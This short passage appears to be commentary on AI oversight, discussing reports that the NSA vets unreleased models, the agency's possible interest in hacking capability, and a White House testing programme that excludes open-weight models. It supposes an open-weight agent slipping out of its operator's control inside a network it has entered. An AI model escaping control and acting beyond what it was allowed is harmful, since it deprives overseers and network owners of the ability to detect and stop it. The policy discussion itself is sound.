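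The NSA might notice a dangerous model before anyone outside the lab that built it. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If this is true, the agency that would gain most from a model that is very good at hacking also helps decide whether others may have it. The NSA has the expertise to evaluate these models, but it could be tempted to see a dangerous hacking ability as useful rather than as a warning sign.

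Most of these checks do not apply to open-weight models. ExecutiveGov reports that in August the White House told developers its voluntary testing programme would exclude such models, and developers cannot see what a downloaded copy is doing. If a state or a criminal lost control of an agent built on an open-weight model, the staff of the network it had entered would probably be the first to notice.
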